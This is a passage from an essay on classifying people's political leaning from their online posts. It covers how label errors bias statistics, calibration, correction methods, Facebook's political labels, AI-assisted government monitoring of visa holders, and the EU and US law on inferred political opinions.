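*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports the same effect in job advertisements that a language model had sorted into remote and on-site work. In the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, the model flagged as remote 10 of the 3,502 jobs that employers had recorded as on-site (0.3%). But it flagged only 26 jobs in all, so 38% of its flags were wrong according to the employers' records. Farahat then checked such cases across the whole dataset against the text of the advertisements, and 86% of the apparent false flags were remote jobs that employers had recorded incorrectly. A few mistakes in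 the reference labels can therefore make a classifier look much worse at finding a rare group than it is.

### Labels that age

Take a two-way label that is right for 80% of people, and suppose that 10% later switch sides, about the rate in Pew Research Center's panel of voters between 2018 and 2020. The share of labels still right is

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

The second product represents people whose label was wrong until they switched to the side it named. If another 10% switched in each later period of the same length, accuracy would fall to about 60% after five periods and keep approaching 50%.

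The calculation assumes that switching is independent of the classifier's errors. This is doubtful, because the users who are hardest to label are probably also the most likely to switch. If half of the switchers were initially mislabeled, accuracy would stay at 80%, because switching would correct as many labels as it made wrong. If none were, accuracy would fall to 70%, but the stored labels would be the same in every case.

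### Comparing groups by their predicted labels

Researchers use predicted labels to ask, for example, whether liberals and conservatives differ in their support for a policy. With equal numbers on each side and a random 20% of each side mislabelled, the group labelled conservative is 80% conservative and 20% liberal, and the other group is the reverse. If C and L are the true averages for conservatives and liberals, the measured difference is

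(0.8C + 0.2L) − (0.2C + 0.8L) = 0.6(C − L)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of conservatives and 20% of liberals, and the two groups are the same size. If 30% of conservatives and 70% of liberals support a policy, the labelled groups will show 38% and 62% support, a gap of 24 points instead of 40. This shrinkage is called attenuation. Under the general rule, which Farahat takes from a 1973 paper by Aigner, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two labelled groups. Attenuation is worse when the groups differ in size. If only 10% of users were conservative, the same 20% error rate would make 69% of the "conservative" labels and 3% of the "liberal" ones wrong, and the measured difference would be 28% of the true one.

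A larger sample contains the same mixture, so it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. In Farahat's job data, the usual 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all 200 samples he drew.

Classification errors can bias a result in any direction when they are related to the other variables in a study. Some researchers assume that errors only attenuate a difference, so any difference they still find ought to be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call this a widespread misconception. The assumption does hold for a simple two-variable regression with random errors. The table shows four patterns of error among 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals.

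| Who gets the wrong label | Labels right | True figures, conservatives v. liberals | Figures by predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random 20% of each side | 80% | 50% v. 40% are over 50 | 48% v. 42% |
| 160 older and 40 younger liberals, 160 younger and 40 older conservatives | 80% | 50% v. 40% are over 50 | 62% v. 28% |
| 150 of the 250 Black liberals | 92.5% | 3% v. 25% are Black | 16% v. 12% |
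| 200 conservatives who post once a week | 90% | 10 v. 10 posts a week | 12.25 v. 8.5 |

The classifier in the second row treats age as a sign of conservatism and more than triples the age gap. The two most accurate classifiers are in the third and last rows. The one in the third row reverses a large difference, as might happen if it had learned to associate some spellings common among Black Americans with conservatism. The one in the last row defaults to "liberal" when it has little evidence, which creates a difference in activity where none exists.

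These errors also occur in real data. TeBlunthuis and his co-authors tested Google's Perspective classifier, which labels comments as toxic or not, on 448,000 comments that people had also labeled by hand. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly called comments toxic more often when the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic with Perspective's labels, but not with the hand labels. In Farahat's data, the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because better-paid jobs had longer advertisements that mentioned remote work only in passing. The measured pay gap was almost 40% too small. The usual check, reading a sample of flagged cases to see how many are right, would not have found the problem, because the errors were in cases the model had not flagged.

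*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. The study repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one. Ideology was among the worst tasks, with error rates above 65% for some combinations of model and prompt, compared with about 5% for detecting humour. The rate should be lower with models better than these 2025 ones, but models' performance on the task accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that the study could explain.

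### Confidence scores and calibration

A natural remedy is to keep only the labels that the classifier is sure about. It requires confidence scores that mean what they appear to mean. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out as predicted, and likewise at every other level. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

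ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of labels in bin m and n is the total. If a classifier reports 95% confidence on 600 labels and is right on 80% of them, and reports 60% on 400 labels and is right on 55%, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low calibration error is not enough to make the scores useful. In a population that is 25% conservative, a program that gave every user a 25% chance of being conservative would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish conservatives from anyone else. A classifier can also be calibrated on average while being overconfident about one group and too cautious about another. Calibration also fails when the balance of liberals and conservatives changes, because the probabilities depend on the base rate.

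Language models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 of them on 18 labelling tasks, two of which concerned ideology. The typical calibration error ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The study also tested Jev, a cheaper model that returns a probability for each possible label. On a task about recognising empathy, Jev was at least 90% confident in its labels for 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were correct. It was well calibrated on some other tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the scores against a small hand-labelled set for each new concept, so good calibration on toxicity is no reason to trust the scores for political leaning.

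Filtering by poorly calibrated scores can remove the wrong cases and make a result worse. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of US central bank meetings by whether they favoured tighter monetary policy, and related the ratings to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. When they kept only the sentences on which the model reported more than 90% confidence, the model's slope fell to 0.026. This is one regression on 37 documents with a small model.

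### What happens when uncertain users are dropped

Even when a classifier's scores are well calibrated, figures based only on the users it labels confidently can be wrong, because those users differ from the rest. Kurnaz and Hale had to leave 56% of their British users unlabelled to reach an F1 score of 0.90 on non-political tweets. Suppose that 20% of users post a great deal about politics and that 70% of them strongly dislike the other side, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 38% of all users strongly dislike the other side. If the classifier is confident about 90% of the heavy posters and 20% of the others, the share among the users it labels is 51%, even if every label is right.

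Dropping uncertain users also affects some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases raises average accuracy but mostly helps groups the classifier already labelled accurately, and can lower accuracy for others. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty is concentrated in groups that are under-represented in the data. In political data, these groups could include young conservatives or religious liberals. A study that dropped its uncertain users might find each side more uniform than it is.

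A researcher can instead use the confidence scores to decide whose leaning to check by hand. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) combines a language model's labels with a limited number of human ones to estimate quantities such as the share of news articles that lean right. The selected cases can represent the others if every case has some chance of selection and the researcher records that chance.

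### Correcting predicted labels with a small sample

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way by combining predicted labels for everyone with reference labels for a few. The researcher draws a random sample of accounts, records each account's chance of selection (π), and obtains a reference label for each. The researcher then trains a second model on the sample to predict the reference label from the predicted label and any other available data, such as the user's age or number of posts. To keep memorised training cases from affecting the predictions, the researcher splits the sample and predicts the users in each part with a model trained on the other parts.

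For every account, the second model gives a probability g that the user is conservative. The researcher calculates a corrected value:

y* = g + (s / π) × (y − g)

Here y is 1 if the reference label is "conservative" and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for accounts in the sample and 0 otherwise. Outside the sample, the corrected value is g. Inside the sample, the formula multiplies the model's error, y − g, by 1/π so that it also represents accounts nobody checked. The researcher then uses y* in the analysis instead of the predicted label.

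In the earlier example, the two-way classifier labelled 4,700 of 10,000 accounts conservative. If the researcher checks 500 of the accounts at random, π is 0.05. On average, 235 of the 500 are labelled conservative, 135 of them wrongly, and another 25 belong to conservatives but are labelled liberal. If the researcher uses the raw labels as g, the errors add up to 25 − 135 = −110. Each error counts 20 times, so the estimate is 4,700 − 2,200 = 2,500, which is the true number.

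Actual samples vary around these averages, and the second model is meant to reduce that variation. With the raw labels as g, the 95% margin of error is about 450 accounts either way. Scaling up the 500 reference labels without the classifier gives a smaller margin, about 370. The second model replaces "conservative" with 0.43 and "liberal" with 0.09, the actual chance that an account with that label belongs to a conservative. This lowers the margin only to about 340, so with a classifier this poor, 10,000 predicted labels add very little to 500 reference labels.

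Keeping the classifier's probabilities helps a little more. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the full probabilities from three language models with the single most likely label on three datasets. After correction by this method, the probabilities gave more precise estimates in all nine comparisons, by 0.6% to 4.1%. But correction increased the total error of the probabilities in five of the six comparisons for hate speech and protest events, because their bias was already small and a few hundred human labels add noise. A researcher still needs such labels to find out whether the bias is small. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. The corrections reduced false discoveries to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

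For political leaning, the reference label is the hardest part. If readers assign it, the method can only correct the classifier to match their impressions. If users report it themselves, the sample is no longer random once some refuse. Readers should also not see the outcome under study. In Farahat's data, the relationship between pay and a person's coding of jobs as remote was about three times as steep when the salary was visible, although the evidence for that difference is not conclusive. A study comparing liberals with conservatives has to sample accounts with both predicted labels, because the conservatives the classifier missed are all among the accounts it labeled liberal.

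*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from different language models, and estimates their error rates from the pattern of agreement. The method requires the models' errors to be unrelated after accounting for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. That is a strong assumption for political leaning, because the models were trained on similar text and may share stereotypes. The paper offers tests that can detect some violations.

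Few researchers have used these corrections. TeBlunthuis and his co-authors reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that classified text automatically, and only one corrected for classification errors. Free software for making the corrections now exists, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several packages.

### Whether errors cancel in large groups

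Pollsters can count a large group accurately without getting every label right, but only if the classifier mislabels as many liberals as conservatives, so that the errors cancel. Equal error rates don't ensure this when one side is larger. In the earlier scoring example, with 30 conservatives and 70 liberals, a classifier that mislabelled 20% of each side counted 38 conservatives.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better total either. In the same group, a classifier that mislabels 10 people on each side is 80% accurate and gets the total of 30 conservatives right. One that mislabels 12 liberals and no conservatives is 88% accurate but counts 42 conservatives. Hopkins and King warned in *A method of automated nonparametric content analysis for social science* (2010) that a classifier with high individual accuracy can be hugely biased about proportions. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev add in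 *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2023) that the bias can grow even as accuracy rises. Both papers recommend estimating the proportions directly, without labelling individuals, but that approach can fail when words change their meaning between the training texts and the new ones.

If the error rates are known, a pollster can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

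true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of conservatives labelled conservative and f is the share of everyone else given that label. In the example, (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. The rates must come from the same population, and for a small group a slight mistake in f matters a great deal, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains. If the pollster of the minor party believes that f is 10% when it is 8%, the formula puts the party's support at 2.6% instead of 5%.

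Trends are more reliable than levels as long as the error rates stay the same. In the example, the measured share would then move in the right direction, by 60% of any real change. But the error rates drift as the news and the users change. If f rose from 20% to 25% while no user's leaning changed, the measured conservative share would rise from 38% to 41.5%.

Errors that cancel out in the total remain in the individual records. The classifier that got the total of 30 right was wrong about 20 of the 100 people, including a third of those it labelled conservative. A campaign or government agency that acts on the records one at a time is exposed to all of those errors.

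### What a stored label should carry

In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks organisations to mark inferences about people in their records as statistically informed guesses. It also asks them to record where the data came from and which AI system made the inference, and to note any flaw they later find in that system. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. Some companies already do part of this. TargetSmart, an American firm that predicts party affiliation where voters have no official party registration, says in *Understanding modeled data* that it labels its predictions "Modeled". The label is useful because many such predictions could be wrong. Pew Research Center (2018) found the modelled party in commercial voter files correct only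 for "a majority of cases".

A fuller record for the retired teacher in Oklahoma might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What the label predicts | Ideology, not party or vote |
| Probability | Conservative 0.72, liberal 0.08, neither 0.20 |
| Source | Name and version of the classifier; 140 public posts; trained on survey answers |
| Date | Posts from January to June 2026, labelled in July 2026 |
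| If there are too few posts | Unknown |

The first field would stop a campaign from treating "conservative" as "Republican" and removing a lifelong Democrat from its list. The probability lets a researcher estimate totals without counting every label as certain. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being conservative, counting labels gives 100 conservatives, while adding calibrated probabilities gives 60. With the date, a later user can adjust for people who have changed sides. If one person in ten has switched, a two-way probability of 0.80 becomes 0.74. With the source, that user can check whether the classifier was trained on people like those in the database, and find the records to correct if it proves faulty.

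Political labels need separate values for "unknown" and "neither", because a lack of evidence about someone's leaning is not evidence that they are a moderate. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) scored X users by the well-known accounts they followed and labelled those with middling scores "Neutral". It gave the same label to users who followed none of these accounts, so the category mixed centrists with people whose leaning was unknown.

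If the classifier in the first example could answer "unknown", and did so for 3,000 of the 4,000 people who were neither, half of them people it would otherwise have labelled conservative, it would label 3,200 accounts conservative instead of 4,700. Of those labels, 63% would be right instead of 43%. The 3,000 would still have to be counted among all users, because a pollster who reported only on people with a label would again be describing mainly those who post about politics.

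## Advertising, government monitoring and the law

Some of the systems that critics call political profiling measure sentiment or look for support for a cause rather than estimate left-right leaning, so they can flag people on either side. Facebook's advertising system did estimate leaning, and Pew Research Center later asked users whether Facebook had classified them correctly.

### Facebook's political labels

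In the 2010s Facebook classed many of its American users as very liberal, liberal, moderate, conservative or very conservative, and advertisers could choose which of these groups to reach. It based these labels on what people posted, liked, commented on and shared, and could also use their activity on other websites that had installed its tracking code. Even users who ignored politics could get a label. Merrill explained in the *New York Times* in 2016 that Facebook might class someone as liberal because most people who liked the same pages, such as the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's page, called themselves liberal.

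In autumn 2018, Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, directed a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to the settings page listing the categories Facebook had assigned them. Facebook had given 51% of them a political label. Of those, 73% said it described their views very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it did not. Self-described moderates were the most likely to say their label was inaccurate, at 36%, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. With about 160 labelled people per group on average, the gap between conservatives and liberals could be due to chance, but the gap between moderates and liberals probably is not.

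This is an imperfect measure of accuracy because people saw the label before they judged it, and "somewhat accurate" is an easy answer to agree with. Nobody in the survey saw a random label for comparison, so the share who would have accepted a wrong one is unknown. The survey is better evidence about awareness. Of all the users, 74% had not known that the list of categories existed, and 51% were uncomfortable with it.

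Facebook's best-known privacy scandal involved inferences about personality rather than political leaning. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million users, mostly through a quiz app that about 270,000 people had installed. It used the data to estimate traits such as neuroticism, and its staff hoped these estimates would help campaigns choose their messages.

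Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed the targeting options that referred to political beliefs, causes and public figures in January 2022. Two years earlier, Google had stopped letting advertisers target election advertisements at people it judged left-leaning or right-leaning. But Meta continued to let American campaigns upload lists of the people they wanted to reach. The campaign, or a firm such as TargetSmart, predicts these people's leanings before the list reaches Meta, and users have no settings page where they can see the prediction.

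### Monitoring by American agencies

In March 2021 a unit of the US Postal Service called the Internet Covert Operations Program tracked posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G mobile networks. It used AI tools on right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Postal Service's inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the unit's searches that spring had exceeded its legal authority because the search terms had no connection with the mail. The unit was looking for protests and did not score anyone's political leaning, but most of the people whose posts it read were probably on the right because of the platforms and subjects it chose.

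In a request to contractors that came to light in February 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for "monitoring and analysis of behavioral and social media sentiment", with posts sorted into positive, neutral and negative. *The Intercept* reported that the agency was looking for criticism of itself as well as threats. Sentiment towards ICE overlaps with left-right leaning but measures something different. For example, a conservative's post would be negative if it complained that ICE deports too few people.

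The State Department uses a programme that officials call Catch and Revoke to look for support for causes. Three trade unions are suing to stop it. Their complaint, UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), cites a March 2025 report by the news site Axios that the programme included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts to find people who appeared to support Hamas. According to McGraw Hill's *Unions Sue Trump Administration over Social Media ‘Surveillance’ Program* (2025), the administration says it searches social media for hostile or threatening posts and revokes some visas on that basis.

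The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) won a separate case over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. Its *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) describes how officials chose their targets. The brief relies on findings from a nine-day trial, which AAUP says the government does not explicitly contest. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people its operators consider anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A team at the Department of Homeland Security wrote dossiers on about 200 protesters and included unchecked allegations by third parties. The letters that referred people to the State Department repeated those allegations as fact. The senior official responsible approved every referral he received.

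This can happen when a guess is stored as a fact, even without a classifier. In the cases the AAUP describes, a website's operators and human analysts did the labelling, so it is unclear how much the AI reviews contributed. The label also fit the evidence poorly, because officials treated support for Palestinians as support for terrorism, much as a two-way classifier has to put everyone in one of two categories.

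The unions allege that the government now looks for a much longer list of views, including criticism of the administration, comments that make light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and opinions that a presidential memorandum of September 2025 groups together, such as "anti-capitalism". Of these, anti-capitalism comes closest to left-right leaning. According to the UAW, the State Department made a social media review mandatory for student and exchange visas in 2025 and extended it that December to H-1B visas for skilled workers. The unions also say that officials count a refusal to make profiles public against applicants, which would make "unknown" an unfavourable label.

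Politicians also monitor one another. Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* that a staff member of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, built a program called Caucus Pulse that went through 114,647 posts on X over about six weeks. Most of the posts came from House members and journalists. The program tracked factions among House Democrats and recorded which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

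### What the courts have decided

Courts that have reached the question of free speech have mostly ruled against the administration, but none of the rulings depended on whether the labels were accurate. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that officials had adopted a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy, and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* reports that the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside in January 2026. He also added a measure to help members of the plaintiff associations challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that measure. The government filed its reply on 29 October 2026, and the appeal awaits a hearing.

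In a second ruling, in July 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended a policy that let consular officers refuse visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research (*Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work*, 2026). He considered the policy viewpoint discrimination. The officers screened CVs and public profiles, and the government inferred people's opinions from their work history.

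In the broadest decision, on 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise in California ruled that Trump policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The student newspaper *Stanford Daily* and the free-speech organisation FIRE brought the challenge. FIRE says the decision is the first to rule directly on the two statutory provisions that the government had used against the students.

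The unions' case deals most directly with automated monitoring, and it is at an early stage. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss it on 1 October 2026 and had not ruled on the programme itself by mid-November. An individual may also wait a long time for a ruling. First Amendment Watch reported that a federal appeals panel ruled by two to one that Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate whom the government wants to deport, must first go through the immigration courts. The panel did not decide whether deporting him for his activism would be constitutional.

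### The case for legitimate use

Researchers who defend these predictions mostly want to count groups, which doesn't require acting on any one person's label. Pollsters, for example, need predicted traits to weight a sample of tweets, but they can publish a total and delete the individual records.

Audits of recommendation algorithms need something similar, because auditors must know which users are liberal and which are conservative to tell whether a platform shows them different news. González-Bailón, Lazer, Barberá and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used Facebook's predictions of users' leaning to study 208 million American adults around the 2020 election. They found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news, and that one part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience.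 No survey could have covered so many people, but the study required Facebook's cooperation, and outsiders can't easily check the labels.

Some questions can be studied without labelling real people. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, created 100,000 automated accounts, had them watch videos of a known slant, and recorded what YouTube suggested next. Researchers can use this method to learn how an algorithm responds to a given viewing history, but not how many people have such a history. To study polarization among people, they still need survey answers or predictions.

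The objection is that a file of predicted leanings is just as useful to someone with worse intentions than the person who made it. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping only totals or by removing names and account details, but promising to be careful doesn't remove it. The visa policy that Boasberg suspended shows that governments may also take an interest in the researchers themselves.

### European law

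The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data "revealing" a person's political opinions unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research that has a basis in law and proper safeguards. A database entry that labels someone "conservative" plainly reveals political opinions, but it is less obvious that the ordinary posts used to infer the label do too.

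In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that data from which a sensitive trait can be deduced have the same protection as data that state it. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and it put the declarations online. These included the names of spouses or partners, from which readers could infer a person's sexual orientation. The case did not concern politics, but the judges relied partly on the word "revealing", which the GDPR also applies to political opinions.

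Taken to its limit, the ruling would make almost every timeline sensitive data, since current language models can guess something sensitive from posts on many subjects. The Court went some way towards that limit in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. The Court also read the exception for public data narrowly. A person who writes "I'm voting Green" in a post anyone can read has probably made that opinion public, but a person who posts about gardening has not made public the political leaning that a classifier infers from those posts.

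From 2017 the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to estimate which parties people might favour, based on social and demographic data and not on their posts. One man learned that it had linked him strongly to a party he did not support. He said the label had upset him and left him feeling exposed, and asked for 1,000 euros. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused him the money. In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person has to show actual damage, but it doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

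Two newer laws restrict what advertisers can do with such labels. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all but the smallest online platforms since February 2024, a platform may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including political opinions. The ban applies even if the user consents, whereas consent can make such profiling lawful under the GDPR. After the European Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could use membership of its groups to get round the ban, the company switched off that option in the EU in June 2024. The ban covers only advertising, so the GDPR would apply instead if a platform used a predicted leaning to choose which posts to recommend.

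The EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political advertisement online must have collected the data directly from the person, with separate explicit consent for political advertising, and may not use profiling based on sensitive data. Advertisers therefore cannot target people by political leanings that a firm has inferred or bought. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than take on the work of complying. As a result, small parties that had never profiled anyone also lost a cheap way to advertise.

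### American law

The United States has no general law that protects data about people's political opinions when private organizations hold it. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a student whom officials target for her views has a constitutional claim, but a shopper whom a data broker labels conservative does not. State privacy laws offer only partial protection. California's law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, which people have a right to see and correct. But its list of sensitive data includes religious beliefs and union membership, not political opinions, and the law generally doesn't cover campaigns because it applies to businesses.

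The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. It also lets people ask for errors to be corrected. The Act defines "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident, so a student on a visa generally can't use it to remove a false claim from a dossier like those the AAUP describes.

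The leading American case on wrong inferences by the government favours the person who was mislabelled. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police officer in Paterson, New Jersey, picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother in 2006. His superiors concluded that he supported the candidate and demoted him. He wasn't involved in the campaign, so he had not exercised the right he was suing over. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that he could sue anyway, because the city's reason for demoting him was what mattered. By the same reasoning, if an official punishes someone over a classifier's label, that person could sue even if the label was wrong.

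A person whom a company has wrongly labelled may not be able to sue it. The credit agency TransUnion had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered the kind of harm that lets a person sue for damages in federal court. The rest had a false label in a file that nobody outside the company had seen. As far as the people concerned can tell, most predicted political leanings are also in files that no outsider has seen.

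### How a person can contest a label

Anyone who wants to contest a label must first find out that it exists. In the EU, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, including what it has inferred, and can ask for that data to be corrected or deleted. They can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the organisation must then stop using it that way. If a decision with serious effects was wholly automated, they can generally demand that a human review it. The Court of Justice has applied the rules on automated decisions to firms that supply a score, if the decision-maker relies heavily on it. A company that sold predicted leanings to employers or landlords might therefore be responsible for the decisions that followed.

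Correction works better for facts than for predictions. A liberal can show that the entry "conservative" is wrong, but she can't show that "conservative, probability 0.72" is wrong, because 28 of every 100 people with that entry are expected to be something else. She can point to flaws in the evidence, such as posts by someone with the same name, or have a statement of her own added. But to correct the label she has to tell the organisation her real politics, which the law was meant to let her keep private. Deletion and objection avoid this, so they are usually the better remedies for someone who doesn't want any label.

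The American immigration cases had no comparable step before the government acted. The trial findings describe officials passing the dossiers to one another, and a lawful resident could first learn of being labelled when arrested.

### Whether monitoring makes people post less

The unions say that government monitoring discourages people from speaking. According to the UAW, noncitizen members have deleted accounts, made them private, removed old posts and stayed away from protests, and some citizens have gone quiet to protect noncitizen relatives and colleagues. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the professors, says that some academics have withdrawn from conferences and public advocacy. These claims come from one side of the litigation and don't show what share of people stopped posting. They are still plausible, because noncitizens who read that others have lost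 their visas have a good reason to stop.

The legal weight of such fears is uncertain. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs complained only that its existence discouraged them from speaking. The unions have avoided that outcome, at least for now, because Hellerstein ruled that they had standing to sue.

Studies of behaviour mostly date from after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the revelations. Views fell abruptly, by a fifth or more depending on the comparison. The articles were legal to read, and readers had no particular reason to think anyone was watching them. But other things also affect how many people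 look up terrorism in a given month, and the study measured reading rather than posting.

*Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) studied something closer to posting, in an experiment with 255 people. Some saw a reminder that the government monitors online activity, and all then said how willing they would be to comment on Facebook about American air strikes on the Islamic State. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who had seen the reminder were less willing to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them. So the effect did not depend on opposing the government. However, the post was hypothetical, and the study does not show how long the reluctance would last.

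Neither study tested what happens when people learn that a program has labelled their politics. Ordinary social pressure also keeps people quiet, according to X users whom Pew Research Center asked why they avoided politics. A before-and-after count of posts by visa holders, compared with similar citizens, would separate the effect of monitoring from that of social pressure better than any evidence so far.

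Any such silence would also make the predictions less accurate. If foreign students stop posting about Gaza, or conservatives leave a platform they believe is watching them, a classifier has less text from which to infer their political leaning.
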